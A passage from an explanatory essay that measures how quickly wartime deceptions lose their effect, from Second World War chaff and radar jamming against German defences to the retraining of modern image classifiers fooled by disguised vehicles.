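# How fast deceptions wear out, from wartime radar jamming to retrained target classifiers

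## What is a countermeasure cycle, and how is its speed measured?

A countermeasure cycle is one round in a wartime contest between an observer and a deceiver. The observer tries to detect or identify targets, using human operators or a machine. The deceiver tries to hide those targets, imitate them or blind the observer. In each cycle, the deceiver introduces a trick, the observer adapts until the trick has largely stopped working, and the deceiver looks for another.

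In the war in Ukraine, for example, drones flew on a few standard radio frequencies in 2023, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025). Engineers built jammers for those frequencies, and drone crews began moving to new ones. SLDinfo's *Why Military Superiority Is Always a Snapshot, Never a Destination* (2026) treats this as the normal course of military technology, in which each advance creates the conditions for the next adaptation. That seems right, but it leaves out how long each round of adaptation takes.

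The length of a round matters more now because the observer is changing. In the Second World War, the observer was usually a person at a radar screen, who could try something different in the middle of a watch. Many observers today are machine-learning models, and someone has to retrain a model and install the new version before it can recognise a disguise it has missed. Software might adapt faster than 1940s electronics, or people might adapt faster than fixed software. Testing either guess requires timing the wartime and modern contests in the same way.

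### Radar, jamming and chaff

Radar works by echo. The U.S. Navy's *General Radar Principles*, a wartime text for new operators, begins with a person shouting in a canyon. He shouts briefly, keeps quiet and times the echo, and from the speed of sound he can work out how far off the cliff is. A radar set does the same with a pulse of radio waves lasting a few millionths of a second. The range is

R = s × t / 2

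where s is the speed of radio waves and t is the time for the trip out and back. Radio waves cover 162,000 nautical miles a second, so an echo that returns after 1,000 microseconds has travelled 162 nautical miles, and the target is 81 away. The antenna sends the pulse out in a narrow beam, so the target's direction is wherever the antenna is pointing when the echo comes in.

The radar set times the echo with a cathode-ray tube, the kind found in old televisions, because the delay is too short for an ordinary stopwatch. A beam of electrons draws a line across the screen at a steady speed. When an echo arrives, the receiver pushes the beam upward for an instant, leaving a spike called a pip. If the beam takes 1,200 microseconds to cross the screen, a pip halfway along marks a target about 50 nautical miles away. Operators called this display the A scope. Another display, the plan position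 indicator (PPI), showed echoes as bright spots on a kind of map.

Reading a ship's range on radar was easier than identifying the ship. Large warships often gave a pip with two peaks, and the pip of a rolling destroyer fluctuated differently from that of a steadier cargo ship. The U.S. Navy's *Radar Operators' Manual Part 3* tells trainees to take notes on the pips of friendly ships whenever they sail in company. A good operator used eye and memory to do much of the work that image classifiers now do.

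Jamming means transmitting radio noise or false signals so that a receiver cannot pick out the true one. A jammer carried by the target starts with a large advantage because its signal travels only one way, while the radar's pulse must travel out and back. At range R, the jamming reaches the radar with a strength proportional to 1/R². The pulse weakens by that factor in each direction, so the echo's strength is proportional to 1/R⁴. The ratio of jamming to echo therefore grows with R², and jamming that is four times as strong as the echo at 20 miles is only equal to it at 10. At closer range, the echo becomes visible through the jamming. For a ship carrying its own jammer, the U.S. Navy estimated that this happened between 2 and 8 miles from the radar, depending on the size of the ship and the power of the jammer.

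Regular jamming signals draw regular patterns on the radar screen, which operators called "railings" or "basket weave", and a patient operator can often find the target's pip as a break in the pattern. Random noise has no such pattern and looks like the faint fuzz that every receiver produces, only taller. The Navy considered it the most effective kind of jamming.

Chaff consists of metal strips that an aircraft drops in bundles, and it needs no transmitter. Each strip is about half as long as the radar's wavelength, because a strip of that length reflects radio energy strongly. For a 600-megahertz radar, which has a wavelength of 50 centimetres, the strips are about 25 centimetres long. The British called the material Window and first used it in the Hamburg raids of July 1943. The Germans called theirs Düppel. Each bundle produces a pip on the radar screen much like an aircraft's. If the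 bundles fall close enough together, their echoes merge into a cloud, and the operator can no longer pick out an aircraft inside it.

A trained operator can tell chaff strips from aircraft. The strips flutter as they fall, so their pips flicker rapidly, while an aircraft's pip pulses more steadily. The strips also drift downwind at about two thirds of the wind's speed. A single cloud dropped from 10,000 feet could interfere with an air-search radar for as long as thirty minutes, but chaff as a deception lasts for months or years. Most of the difficulty in measuring that longer period comes from the observer's side.

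### How an image classifier learns

An image classifier is a long formula containing a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. An image goes in as a grid of brightness values, and a score for each category comes out: 0.2 for tank, say, and 0.7 for truck. Engineers start with images that people have labelled. For each image a program computes an error, commonly the negative logarithm of the score for the correct label. If the picture shows a tank, a score of 0.2 gives an error of about 1.6, and a score of 0.9 would give about 0.1. The program then calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

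new weight = old weight − η × (change in error per unit change in the weight)

where η is a small step size. After many passes through the labelled images the scores improve. If the examples were varied enough, they also improve on new pictures of the same kind.

After training, engineers normally freeze the model's weights, test it on images they had set aside, and copy it to the equipment that will use it. Some systems keep learning in the field, but a model that changes after its test is hard to approve. When the weights are fixed, what the camera records doesn't affect how the model classifies later images, so a model that misses a truck on Monday will miss it on Friday if given the same picture.

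A detector is a related model that also marks where in the image the object is. According to *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, a reconnaissance drone already in service in Russia's Lancet-E strike system has software that detects, identifies and tracks targets automatically.

Training gives little assurance that a detector will work on images unlike its training examples, which engineers call out-of-distribution images. The zebra-striped trucks of the war in Ukraine are one attempt to produce such images on purpose. The detector still computes scores for these images, but it may score a wrong label highly or mark nothing. Either error is called a silent failure when it occurs without an alarm.

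The usual remedy is retraining. Engineers collect and label pictures of the disguised object, then train the model further from its existing weights. They include old examples too, because a model retrained only on striped trucks can get worse at recognizing plain ones. Redeployment then involves testing, approving and installing the new version.

### Five stages of recovery

Somebody has to notice the deception and diagnose it, then devise, test and approve a fix and distribute it to the units that need it, whether the observer is a radar crew or a model.

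How quickly a victim notices a countermeasure depends heavily on its type. *Weapon Systems and Information War*, a Cold War study, separates countermeasures that disrupt a signal from those that deceive the victim into accepting a false signal as true. Noise jamming disrupts, and an operator can hardly overlook it. Japanese crews used deception when they fitted small boats called sampans with reflectors that made them look like large ships on American radar. They sent the sampans ahead of a convoy to draw attackers away. Both tricks start a countermeasure cycle, but the sampans produced nothing on the screen that looked wrong, so they could work for some time before the Americans knew there was a problem to solve.

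**Diagnosing** means finding the cause of the trouble. A spoiled radar picture could come from an enemy jammer, a friendly radar nearby, a thunderstorm or a bad component. If the pattern stayed the same wherever the antenna pointed, the fault was probably inside the set, although very strong jamming could look the same until the operator turned down the receiver. To expose a floating or airborne decoy, the crew plotted its track and compared it with the wind. This took minutes, and the U.S. Navy conceded that the enemy might need only a few. The worst outcome was for an operator to blame his own equipment and switch it off. Engineers responsible for a classifier face a similar problem when its detections fall, because the cause could be paint, snow, a dirty lens, a new type of vehicle, or fewer vehicles.

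**Devising** a fix might mean designing a new circuit, or gathering labelled images and retraining a classifier. Both depend on information from people at the front. The Navy wanted operators to report the nature of any jamming at once, partly so that designers could build better devices against it.

**Testing and approving** the fix shows that it works and does no harm elsewhere. The Joint Countermeasures Committee (1945) wrote in the preface to a catalogue of anti-jamming circuits that it expected tests on prototype radars to produce proper specifications for resistance to jamming.

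**Distributing** can be slow and tedious. The committee planned to send catalogue holders a description of each new circuit, but someone still had to build and fit it. Written advice also had to be delivered, and a covering letter dated 18 April in the U.S. Navy's *Radar Operator's Manual* (1945) tells recipients to insert replacement pages by hand and destroy the old ones. A model's weights are a file that can be copied quickly, but getting that file to every drone or vehicle that runs the model may be slow.

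The useful life of a deception, L, is the time from its first use until the observer has largely recovered. To a first approximation it is the sum of the five durations, less any time the observer saved by working in advance:

L = noticing + diagnosing + devising + testing and approving + distributing − time saved in advance

In an invented example, noticing takes 10 days, diagnosing 15, devising 30, testing and approving 20, and distributing 35, for a total of 110. The observer had already fitted half its units with a data link, which saves 10 days of distribution, so L is 100. If better tools make devising ten times faster, cutting it from 30 days to 3, L falls only to 73. Knowing that engineers can retrain a model overnight may therefore help little in predicting how long a disguise will last.

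Preparation can shorten any of the stages. U.S. Navy test results indicated that an experienced operator using elementary techniques could find targets despite several times the jamming power that would defeat a novice. The Navy also advised ships sailing together to tune their radars to different frequencies so that one jammer could not blind them all. If preparation fully counters a deception, L is zero and the deception never works.

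### The renewal gap and the protected share

The observer's recovery ends one deception. The deceiver then needs another, and the time between the failure of the old one and the first use of its successor is the renewal gap, G. Over a full cycle of L + G days the deceiver has protection for L of them, so the protected share of time is

L / (L + G)

All the figures in this table are invented.

| Useful life L (days) | Renewal gap G (days) | Protected share | New deceptions needed per year |
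|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | two thirds | about 2.4 |
| 10 | 5 | two thirds | about 24 |
| 10 | 50 | one sixth | about 6 |

With L at 10 and G at 5, the contest runs ten times as fast as with L at 100 and G at 50, and the deceiver is protected for the same share of the time. However, it must come up with ten times as many new tricks, and it may run out of ideas, equipment or money. With L at 10 and G at 50, only the observer has sped up, and the deceiver is exposed five days in six.

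The share depends only on the ratio of L to G. *System on System Competition in Defense Innovation* attributes to the American strategist Andrew Marshall the view that the relative speed of innovation matters most in a long competition, and the ratio makes that view somewhat more precise. A short useful life is therefore weak evidence that the observer is winning. If the deceiver always has a successor ready, G is zero and the share is 100 per cent, however briefly each trick works.

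Random Services' *Alternating Renewal Processes* describes the standard mathematical model for this kind of cycle, in which a device runs until it fails, waits for a replacement, and runs again. In the long run, the share of time it spends running equals the average running time divided by the sum of the average running time and the average wait. The times have to be averaged before dividing. If one deception lasts 190 days and another lasts 10, each followed by a 50-day gap, the deceiver is protected for 200 days out of 300, or two thirds. Calculating a share for each deception and then averaging the two gives 48 per cent, which is wrong because it counts the short cycle as heavily as the long one.

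The model also assumes that each cycle is a fresh draw from the same distribution, but in war, an observer who has beaten one kind of chaff will probably beat the next kind sooner.

The formula also treats deceptions as failing on a particular day, when they usually fade. If protection declines in a straight line over 100 days, the useful life is 50 days if "largely recovered" means half recovery, and 80 if it means four fifths. Deceivers also run several deceptions together. If two each work two thirds of the time and fail independently, the deceiver is unprotected only one ninth of the time. Independence is doubtful, though, since one new radar may defeat both. The formula also treats every day alike, when one night's protection during a landing might be worth more than a quiet month's.

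### Three speeds that get confused

The observer's "answer" to a deception can be dated to the first workaround, to a technical fix, or to when most units have that fix, and these dates can be far apart.

A workaround uses existing equipment. U.S. Navy operators could adjust the receiver's gain (its volume control), tune it slightly off the jammer's frequency, or search the windward edge of a chaff cloud for targets that had strayed outside it. In effect, one person went through all five stages in a few minutes, including telling the next watch what had worked. A technical fix changes the equipment. The Navy had two receiver circuits that made it easier to work through chaff clutter, but only the more modern sets had them. Operators with older sets still had to manage with the gain control.

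In the invented case of 100 days, a crew might find a workaround on day 12, the approved fix would exist on day 75, and most units would have it on day 100. All three dates are correct, but comparing the workaround date in one war with the full distribution date in another would be badly misleading. Which date marks the end of the deception's useful life depends on how much of the observer's performance each step restores. If the workaround restores most of it, the useful life ends on day 12, and the later steps mainly help recover the rest.

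A classifier with fixed weights cannot adapt on its own, so any workaround has to come from the people using it. They can lower the score at which it reports a target, which causes more false alarms, or go back to watching the video themselves. Either way, someone must first notice that the model is missing targets.

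## How quickly did German air defence recover from chaff?

German night fighters had a working substitute for close radar control about three and a half weeks after the RAF first used chaff against them. Devices that helped ground operators find aircraft among the chaff reached units in large numbers after about four months, and most night fighters had a new radar after about six. The radars that aimed anti-aircraft guns were still vulnerable after eight months. Chaff therefore stayed useful for anywhere from under a month to most of a year, depending on which part of the defence one counts.

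### Two air forces keep the same secret

Britain and Germany both had chaff well before either used it. *Operation Gomorrah* (Grant, 2007) reports that the RAF had tested its chaff, codenamed Window, and had it ready by early 1942, but then held it back for more than a year. Air Chief Marshal Arthur Harris, who led the RAF's Bomber Command, said the main reason was fear that the Germans would copy it and cripple Britain's own radar. German commanders held back for a similar reason, according to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*.

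German secrecy went further. According to an Allied post-war report, partly transcribed by CDV&T, a Dutch foundation that studies German wartime electronics, German work on chaff began in 1940, and the authorities soon banned all work on it and even discussion of it. O'Dell, in *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute*, dates a ban to 1942. In this account, Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, was frightened by the results of German trials and stopped further experiments, including those to find a defence.

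No such ban can have been complete for long. CDV&T's *Düppel considerations* summarises a German chronology, which the radar historian Fritz Trenkle dated to about December 1943. On 29 October 1942 a section of the German air ministry called for immediate action against chaff. On 10 December Dr Plendl, who ran German high-frequency research, received orders to start work on countermeasures. On 6 January 1943, 199 days before the British first used chaff, the test station at Werneuchen reported on chaff interference and recommended looking into Professor H. G. Müller's method, which used the Doppler effect. The chronology was compiled after the disaster, when engineers had good reason to show that they had seen it coming, so it is better evidence that the work existed than of how hard anyone pursued it.

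The British made better use of the wait. Churchill authorised chaff only after they had developed modifications to limit its effect on their own radars. They also had some luck when a German crew defected to Scotland on 9 May 1943 in a night fighter with its Lichtenstein radar still aboard. Examining the radar confirmed that strips cut for the German ground radars would work against it too.

### The first night

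German night defence relied on a system called Himmelbett ("four-poster bed"), which divided the approaches to Germany into boxes about 20 miles wide. Long-range Freya radars gave the first warning. Within a box, one Würzburg radar tracked a bomber and another tracked a German fighter, while a ground controller directed the fighter pilot by radio. Once the fighter was close, its crew located the bomber by eye or with their onboard Lichtenstein radar. Smaller Würzburgs aimed searchlights and flak.

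The Würzburg radars had a wavelength of 53.6 centimetres and Lichtenstein had a wavelength of 61 centimetres, so strips about 27 centimetres long affected both. Freya, whose wavelength was more than four times as long, still gave Hamburg over an hour's warning on the night of 24/25 July 1943.

Grant says 791 crews took off for Hamburg that night. In each aircraft, someone pushed a bundle of strips down a chute every minute. O'Dell says 746 bombers dropped 92 million strips, which produced echoes like those of 11,000 aircraft. One German radar operator described "an indecipherable jumble of echo points". Ground controllers lost track of both bombers and fighters, and the searchlights moved aimlessly.

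Bomber Command lost 12 of the 791 aircraft, or 1.5 per cent. The military-history blog Weapons and Warfare also gives the figure of 12. A raid on Hamburg in similar weather a year earlier had lost 7.2 per cent of its aircraft, and Grant gives 6 per cent as the usual loss on earlier Hamburg missions. At those rates, Bomber Command would have lost about 57 or 47 aircraft. By that estimate, chaff saved between 35 and 45 bombers on its first night.

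German defenders noticed the problem within minutes. They can't have taken much longer to diagnose it, since German engineers had been studying chaff for years. Nearly all the delay came from the later stages of recovery.

### Fighters that could do without close control

The quickest response to chaff was a tactic the Germans were already using. On 27 June, four weeks before Hamburg, Major Hajo Herrmann had proposed sending single-seat day fighters over a city while bombers were attacking it. The pilots would see their targets by the light of searchlights, flares and the fires below, sometimes as silhouettes against cloud. The flak crews would fire only up to an agreed height, and the fighters would stay above it. German defences shot down 30 of the 653 bombers that attacked Cologne on 3/4 July, and Herrmann's pilots shot down 12 of those 30.

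The tactic became known as Wilde Sau ("Wild Boar"). It did not need radar in the fighter, so chaff could not disrupt it. On 29 July, five days after the first Hamburg raid, the staff officer Viktor von Loßberg proposed a plan based on it to the Luftwaffe's leaders, who adopted it. General Josef Kammhuber, who had built the Himmelbett system, had wanted to keep close control and produce more radars. The Hamburg raids badly weakened his position, and he lost his command that November.

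The day fighters used in Wilde Sau lacked the instruments for landing blind, and pilots who couldn't find a gap in the clouds had to bale out. Accidents rose sharply in the autumn, and the Luftwaffe gave up the tactic in spring 1944.

A second tactic, Zahme Sau ("Tame Boar"), lasted longer. Twin-engined night fighters no longer had to stay in their boxes. Controllers tracked the whole bomber stream using radar, ground observers, intercepted radio signals and shadowing aircraft, and broadcast a running commentary on its position and course. Fighters gathered at beacons, flew into the stream and hunted for targets themselves.

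Chaff was a poor defence against large groups of fighters sent into the bomber stream. It hid each bomber inside a cloud, but the cloud showed where the stream was going. A controller guiding one fighter to one bomber needed to know both positions accurately, but a rough position was enough to send fifty fighters into a stream of several hundred bombers.

The Luftwaffe first used Zahme Sau in strength on 17/18 August, 24 days after chaff was first used, against an RAF raid on the rocket research station at Peenemünde. Bomber Command lost about 7 per cent of the force it sent. Harris had accepted bright moonlight for this one raid, and it must have helped the fighters.

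The British responded in less than two weeks. In late August, bomber crews began transmitting engine noise on the frequency of the running commentary, and losses in a raid on Mönchengladbach were 3.8 per cent. In October, specially equipped Lancasters began carrying German speakers who listened for the controllers and jammed up to three frequencies at once. On a Stuttgart raid that also had a good diversion, losses fell to 1.2 per cent. German controllers began sending directions through a forces' radio station, using waltzes to indicate Munich and jazz to indicate Berlin, until the British jammed that too. The contest over voice radio moved much faster than the one over radar, mostly because neither side had to rebuild thousands of sets.

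### Finding an aircraft inside the cloud

Radar operators could sometimes manage without new equipment by watching for a pip that moved quickly among the slow ones from chaff. A bomber flying at 100 metres a second covers a kilometre in ten seconds.

American radar crews also learned to work through chaff. German bombers began dropping Düppel (German chaff) in the Mediterranean in the first week of August 1943, according to Price (1985), in *The Evolution of Electronic Warfare Equipment and Techniques in the USA*. On the night of 5 September they used it near Bizerte in Tunisia, where American crews were directing searchlights by radar. False echoes made the sets along the coast almost useless for a time. The crews soon noticed that the false echoes were weak when they pointed their antennas up at about 45 degrees, and that the screens were clear out to about 15,000 yards, so they could still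 pick up bombers within that range. Radars farther inland had little trouble.

This workaround took only a single night, but the test was easy because the Germans rarely sent more than twenty bombers and could not lay chaff clouds anything like those over Hamburg. Bizerte also shows that the British had less to fear from imitation than they thought. The Luftwaffe was using its own chaff within about two weeks, but it had too few bombers to do much with it.

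German operators facing hundreds of bombers needed technical help. The most important device was Würzlaus ("Würzburg louse"), an attachment that used the Doppler effect. As an aircraft approaches a radar, each wave it reflects has a slightly shorter way back than the one before, so the echo returns at a slightly higher frequency. The shift is

f = 2v / λ

where v is the target's speed towards the radar and λ is the wavelength. For a Würzburg, with λ at 0.536 metres, a bomber approaching at 100 metres a second shifts the echo by about 373 hertz. Strips drifting in at 10 metres a second shift it by about 37.

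The radar transmitted at about 560 million hertz, and a single pulse, lasting two millionths of a second, was too short to measure a shift of 373 hertz. Würzlaus therefore compared one pulse with the next. A small oscillator gave every pulse the same starting point in the wave's cycle, and the receiver compared each echo with that reference. At 3,750 pulses a second, the bomber's echo slipped by about a tenth of a cycle between pulses. It alternately reinforced and opposed the reference, so its pip fluctuated rapidly. The echo from the strips changed about ten times more slowly.

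The method could not pick out an aircraft flying across the beam, because such an aircraft has no speed towards the radar and produces no shift. Strong wind was also a problem, because it gave the strips a shift of their own. In spring 1944 a few radars received another attachment, Windlaus, that let the operator compensate for this.

A separate device, Nürnberg, let operators listen through headphones for the rise and fall in echo strength caused by an aircraft's turning propellers. The strips did not produce this variation.

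Engineers demonstrated a version of Würzlaus at Werneuchen on 10 August, 17 days after the first Hamburg raid. They demonstrated an improved version together with Nürnberg on 11 September, 49 days after the raid. Neither date marks the recovery, because neither demonstration gave operators in the field a working set. Price dates large-scale use of both devices to November 1943, and their presence on most flak-control radars to spring 1944. German industry built between 3,000 and 4,000 of the main Würzburg model during the war, so fitting even half of them was a large task.

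By the summer of 1944, practically all the small Würzburg radars around Cherbourg had some or all of the modifications, according to wartime American radar magazine articles reproduced in CDV&T's *RCM (also known ECM) versus Wurzburg (Würzburg)*. The Allies at first thought the modifications were ineffective because they seriously reduced the radar's range, but German prisoners told them otherwise.

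The devices worked up to a point. Price reports a claim that Würzlaus could cope with chaff echoes up to three times the height of the aircraft's. Echoes from many bundles partly cancel one another, so their combined height grows roughly as the square root of the number of bundles. If one bundle looks like one bomber, three times the height means about nine bundles in the small volume of sky that the radar examines at any moment. This rough calculation suggests that bombers could easily counter Würzlaus by dropping more chaff. The U.S. Eighth Air Force began using chaff in December 1943 and dropped 40 tons of it in February 1944 and 355 tons in May, partly because it was sending more bombers.

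A later device, K-laus, was supposed to cope with chaff echoes 15 to 20 times as high as the aircraft's, or 225 to 400 bundles by the same arithmetic. Only about 125 radars had it when the war ended.

On 24/25 March 1944, exactly eight months after chaff was first used, very strong winds scattered both the strips and the bombers. O'Dell attributes 50 of that night's 72 losses to radar-guided flak, at a time when fighters normally shot down far more bombers than flak did. The wind also pushed bombers out of the stream, where gunners could target them individually, so missing chaff can't explain all 50. But if the gun-control radars did so much better on the one night when the chaff blew away, it is hard to believe that they had largely recovered from it.

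### A radar with a longer wavelength

The Luftwaffe protected its airborne radar from chaff by changing the wavelength. Lichtenstein had worked at about 490 megahertz. Its replacement, SN-2, initially worked at about 85 to 91 megahertz, a wavelength of roughly 3.4 metres. Chaff strips would have to be about 1.7 metres long to match it, so the 27-centimetre strips dropped over Hamburg were far too short to disrupt it.

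SN-2 needed large antennas that could slow a fighter by up to 50 kilometres an hour. Early sets also could not track a target closer than about 900 metres, so crews had to keep an older Lichtenstein set for the final approach until improved versions of SN-2 arrived in early 1944.

According to CDV&T's *Some Aspects of German Airborne Radar Technology, 1942 to 1945* (2006), SN-2 was a crash programme, but Telefunken, its manufacturer, based it on a set from 1942/43. The Germans also expected the British to jam Lichtenstein eventually, because its frequency was close to that of the Würzburgs. SN-2 entered service in the second half of 1943, and according to O'Dell, most night fighters carried it by early 1944.

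| Step in the German recovery | Date | Time since first use |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders adopt Wilde Sau on a larger scale | 29 July 1943 | 5 days |
| First Würzlaus demonstration | 10 August | 17 days |
| Zahme Sau in strength | 17/18 August | 24 days |
| Improved Würzlaus and Nürnberg demonstrated | 11 September | 49 days |
| Both devices in large-scale use | By November | About 100 to 130 days |
| SN-2 on most night fighters | Early 1944 | About 160 to 220 days |
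| Both devices on most flak-control radars | By spring 1944 | About 220 to 310 days |

### Reading the loss rates

Judged by bomber losses, the German recovery looks very fast. Over the first three Hamburg raids the RAF lost 57 aircraft in 2,355 sorties, or 2.4 per cent. In three raids on Berlin between 23 August and 4 September it lost 125 in 1,669, or 7.5 per cent. The loss rate had tripled in about a month.

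Geography explains some of the difference between Hamburg and Berlin. Bombers could reach Hamburg by flying over the North Sea and crossing little German land. Berlin is far inland, so crews had to fly over defended territory in both directions. The longer flight also suited the new tactics, because controllers had more time to work out where the stream was going and fighters had more time inside it. Zahme Sau would probably have looked less effective over Hamburg than over Berlin even if German skill had not changed between July and September.

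Comparing raids on the same city removes that problem. On the four Hamburg raids that used chaff, all within ten days, the loss rates were 1.5, 2.2, 3.6 and 4.1 per cent, or about 12, 17 and 28 aircraft for the first three. The rise from 12 to 17 could easily be chance, but the rise to 28 is less likely to be. It came before any new device had been demonstrated, so improvisation by pilots, controllers and operators probably explains it. However, weather and luck also affect losses on any single night, and four raids are not many.

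Bomber Command's analysts tried to separate the causes by comparing operations before and after each new countermeasure, according to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963). They used flak damage to gauge the gunners' performance and reported attacks to gauge the fighters'. This was sensible, but most of the evidence came from aircraft that returned, so it largely missed the fighter attacks that destroyed their targets.

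The answer also depends on the threshold for recovery. O'Dell cites RAF studies in which losses of 5 per cent, sustained for three months, made a bomber force unacceptably less effective. If recovery means exceeding that level on a single night, the Germans had recovered by 17/18 August. Average losses over Germany were 4.1 per cent in November, 4.4 in December and 6.3 in January 1944, so by monthly average recovery took about six months.

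Even the January figure was not due to SN-2 alone. By then German receivers could also pick up the bombers' own navigation and tail-warning radars, which crews often left on for the whole flight.

### Slow to notice, quick to reply

Bomber Command needed a new deception by early 1944, but it was slow to find out why chaff was failing. Rising losses could have come from better radar, better tactics, bad routes or weather. Analysts already mapped each raid's routes, fighter attacks and known losses. They also had intercepted radio traffic that revealed the movements of German fighter units, but they had not been marking these on the maps. The Air Ministry's history concedes that they would probably have understood the losses sooner if they had done so.

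The analysts had already suggested splitting the bombers into smaller forces or sending them on widely separated routes. Headquarters liked the idea but wanted proof that the old tactics had stopped working. Harris ordered the change only after several heavy losses early in 1944. Losses then fell steadily, except in two March raids, on Berlin and Nuremberg, that did not use the new tactics. The RAF lost 95 of 795 bombers at Nuremberg.

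Those changes dealt with the fighters' tactics, but the Allies still did not understand the SN-2 radar. CDV&T says SN-2 misled Allied intelligence for more than eight months and suggests that its antenna helped. Each antenna rod assembly was 1.15 metres long, so anyone measuring it in a photograph would conclude that the radar worked at about 130 megahertz, among the ordinary Freya signals. Hidden coils lowered the true frequency to around 90 megahertz. The name also misled the British, who thought they already knew what "Lichtenstein" was.

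On 13 July 1944 a German crew landed a night fighter at Woodbridge in England, apparently by mistake, with a complete SN-2 aboard. CDV&T dates the Allied discovery of how the radar worked to about two weeks later. Making chaff to jam it was then fairly simple, because the British already knew how to make long strips. In June they had dropped a folded "concertina" version to make German coastal radars show nonexistent invasion fleets. The Allies had gone more than eight months without knowing what length to cut for SN-2, but once they knew, cutting the strips probably took weeks.

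Going by these dates, chaff protected British bombers from airborne radar for about six months, then failed to for about another six. The formula from the previous section gives a protected share of about one half. Cutting strips faster would hardly have changed that share, because finding the problem took up nearly all of the renewal gap.

The Germans had prepared for Allied jamming by planning from the start to spread SN-2 over several frequencies. A manual from mid-1944 already covered a wide range of them. Allied jamming spoiled only some of the bands. According to CDV&T, the Germans had assumed that a new system would often last less than a year, which was about right for SN-2 in its original form.

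### Why did knowing about chaff help so little?

German engineers had years of warning about chaff and a proposed Doppler method in January, and they demonstrated a fix only 17 days after Hamburg. They are very unlikely to have designed the first Würzlaus in those 17 days. The warning saved them a good deal of time in devising a fix, but they had done almost nothing to install it on thousands of radars.

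Würzlaus went from its first demonstration to large-scale use in about three months, and more than six months separated the January report from the first Hamburg raid. A crash programme starting in January might therefore have equipped many Würzburgs before the raid in July. But people weren't persuaded to start one until Hamburg. The German Research Foundation's archive entry *Investigation into the fundamental possibilities of protecting ground radar installations* lists a high-priority contract for chaff research that was approved only in 1943. Bans on discussion probably also delayed preparations, since they kept the danger from many of the people who would have had to make them.

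Fitting Würzlaus earlier would not have saved Himmelbett either, because heavy chaff could overload it, and the chaff over Hamburg was certainly heavy. The defence needed a method that did not depend on tracking each bomber, but Kammhuber stood by the old one until chaff made it unworkable.

According to Weapons and Warfare, Kammhuber argued after the war that the British had introduced chaff at exactly the right moment. He said German manufacturers could probably have produced large numbers of resistant radars if the British had used chaff earlier, but by July 1943 the V-2 rocket and other programmes had left hardly any spare capacity. He had an obvious interest in this explanation because it makes his own system look less responsible, but it is consistent with the slow spread of the new equipment.

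Harris thought it foolish to delay using chaff for fear of teaching the Germans something they almost certainly knew, and he was right that they knew it. But Bomber Command had only 88 four-engined bombers available in January 1942, compared with 978 in July 1943. In 1942 the same surprise would have protected a much smaller force, dropping far fewer strips, when German industry had more capacity to respond. Still, crews were being lost while the chaff stayed in storage, with average losses between 4 and 5 per cent for much of 1942.

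## How did jammers and gun-control radars keep answering each other?

American bombers began jamming German gun-control radar in October 1943. Over the next nineteen months, both sides changed their equipment several times, and each often had a countermeasure to the other's latest change long before most of its own crews could use it.

The American jammer, Carpet, was a five-watt transmitter that broadcast noise on the frequencies of the Würzburg radars that aimed German flak. An American laboratory designed it early in 1942, according to the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy's *Electronics Warfare* (1945), an official American account. In May 1943 the Eighth Air Force, which bombed Germany from England by day, put a radar-warning receiver in one of its bombers and learned that German gunners used Würzburg even in clear weather. That September its bombers began using radar to bomb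 through cloud. Gunners who could not see the bombers had to aim by radar too, so jamming became much more valuable.

On 8 October, 42 bombers carrying Carpet joined a raid on Bremen. Price reports the loss of one of them and 29 of the 327 bombers without it. Over the first four raids, bombers with Carpet had a loss rate of 7.5 per cent, against 12.6 per cent for the rest.

Carpet probably did not cause that whole difference. It did not hinder German fighters, which accounted for about two thirds of American bomber losses that autumn, so removing every flak loss from the unprotected groups would have lowered their loss rate only to about 8.4 per cent. Flak may have crippled some of the bombers that fighters shot down, and Carpet could have prevented some of those losses too. But only two bomb groups had Carpet, and their place in the formation or luck could explain part of the difference.

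### The Germans spread their frequencies

German signals officers had expected jamming since February 1942, when British paratroops captured parts of a Würzburg on the French coast. They asked Telefunken for a way to change the radar's frequency quickly, but CDV&T points out that the designers had built it to keep its frequency as steady as possible.

Telefunken's solution was a modification called Wismar. Würzburgs originally worked between 553 and 566 megahertz, which the Germans named the A band. Wismar added a B band from 517 to 529 megahertz. The Luftwaffe began fitting it as soon as Carpet appeared, and by March 1944, five months after the Bremen raid, a substantial share of the radars had it.

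A good crew with practice could change frequency within a band in less than a minute. Changing bands took about four minutes and needed a mechanic. Captured operators later estimated that after a change they could track for about three minutes before the jamming reached the new frequency. That gave a gun battery plenty of time to fire, since its shells took about 20 seconds to reach the bombers.

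On these figures, jamming works for one minute and then fails for three, so it protects the bombers a quarter of the time. If the radar crew has to change bands, the jamming works for four minutes and fails for three, which protects the bombers four sevenths of the time. Both calculations assume that the radar crew can find a clear frequency, which became much harder late in 1944.

Freya, the early-warning radar, also spread across a wider range of frequencies. Allied aircraft jammed it with a transmitter called Mandrel, sometimes circling in a group to hide the bombers approaching behind them. The RAF often flew these Mandrel screens on nights when it had no raid planned, so the Germans could not treat jamming as a warning. Freya originally used frequencies between 120 and 130 megahertz, and by the end of the war it used anything from 57 to 187 megahertz.

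### Barrage jamming and spot jamming

For barrage jamming, technicians on the ground received a weekly chart of the frequencies that Würzburg radars were using. Before take-off, they set each Carpet jammer in the formation to a slightly different frequency so that the formation covered the whole band. The radio operator only had to switch his set on as the bombers reached the flak and off as they left it.

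Each Carpet jammed a strip of frequencies two or three megahertz wide. The average number of jammers covering any one frequency was therefore

coverage = (number of jammers × width of each strip) / total width of the radar's bands

In October 1943 a formation of 20 bombers had about 15 megahertz to jam. Each Carpet jammer covered a strip 2.5 megahertz wide, so one per aircraft could cover that range about 3.3 times over (20 × 2.5 / 15). By the summer of 1944 a squadron had only 12 aircraft, and the A and B bands together were 25 megahertz wide, so one Carpet per aircraft would cover them only 1.2 times. Two per aircraft would have doubled that, but at the end of May fewer than one in ten of the Eighth Air Force's heavy bombers had even one.

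Spot jamming made better use of scarce jammers. A crew member swept a receiver through the Würzburg frequencies until he heard the growl of a radar tracking his formation. He switched on a Carpet jammer and adjusted it until a noise like rushing water drowned out the growl, then searched for the next radar. Now and then he briefly turned a jammer off to check that its target was still there. If the German crew had changed frequency, he could retune the jammer to match.

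American engineers in England built about 20 of the first receivers by hand, starting from a standard aircraft radio. In May 1944 the first bombers with spot-tuned Carpets began jamming the B band, about two months after many Würzburgs became able to use it.

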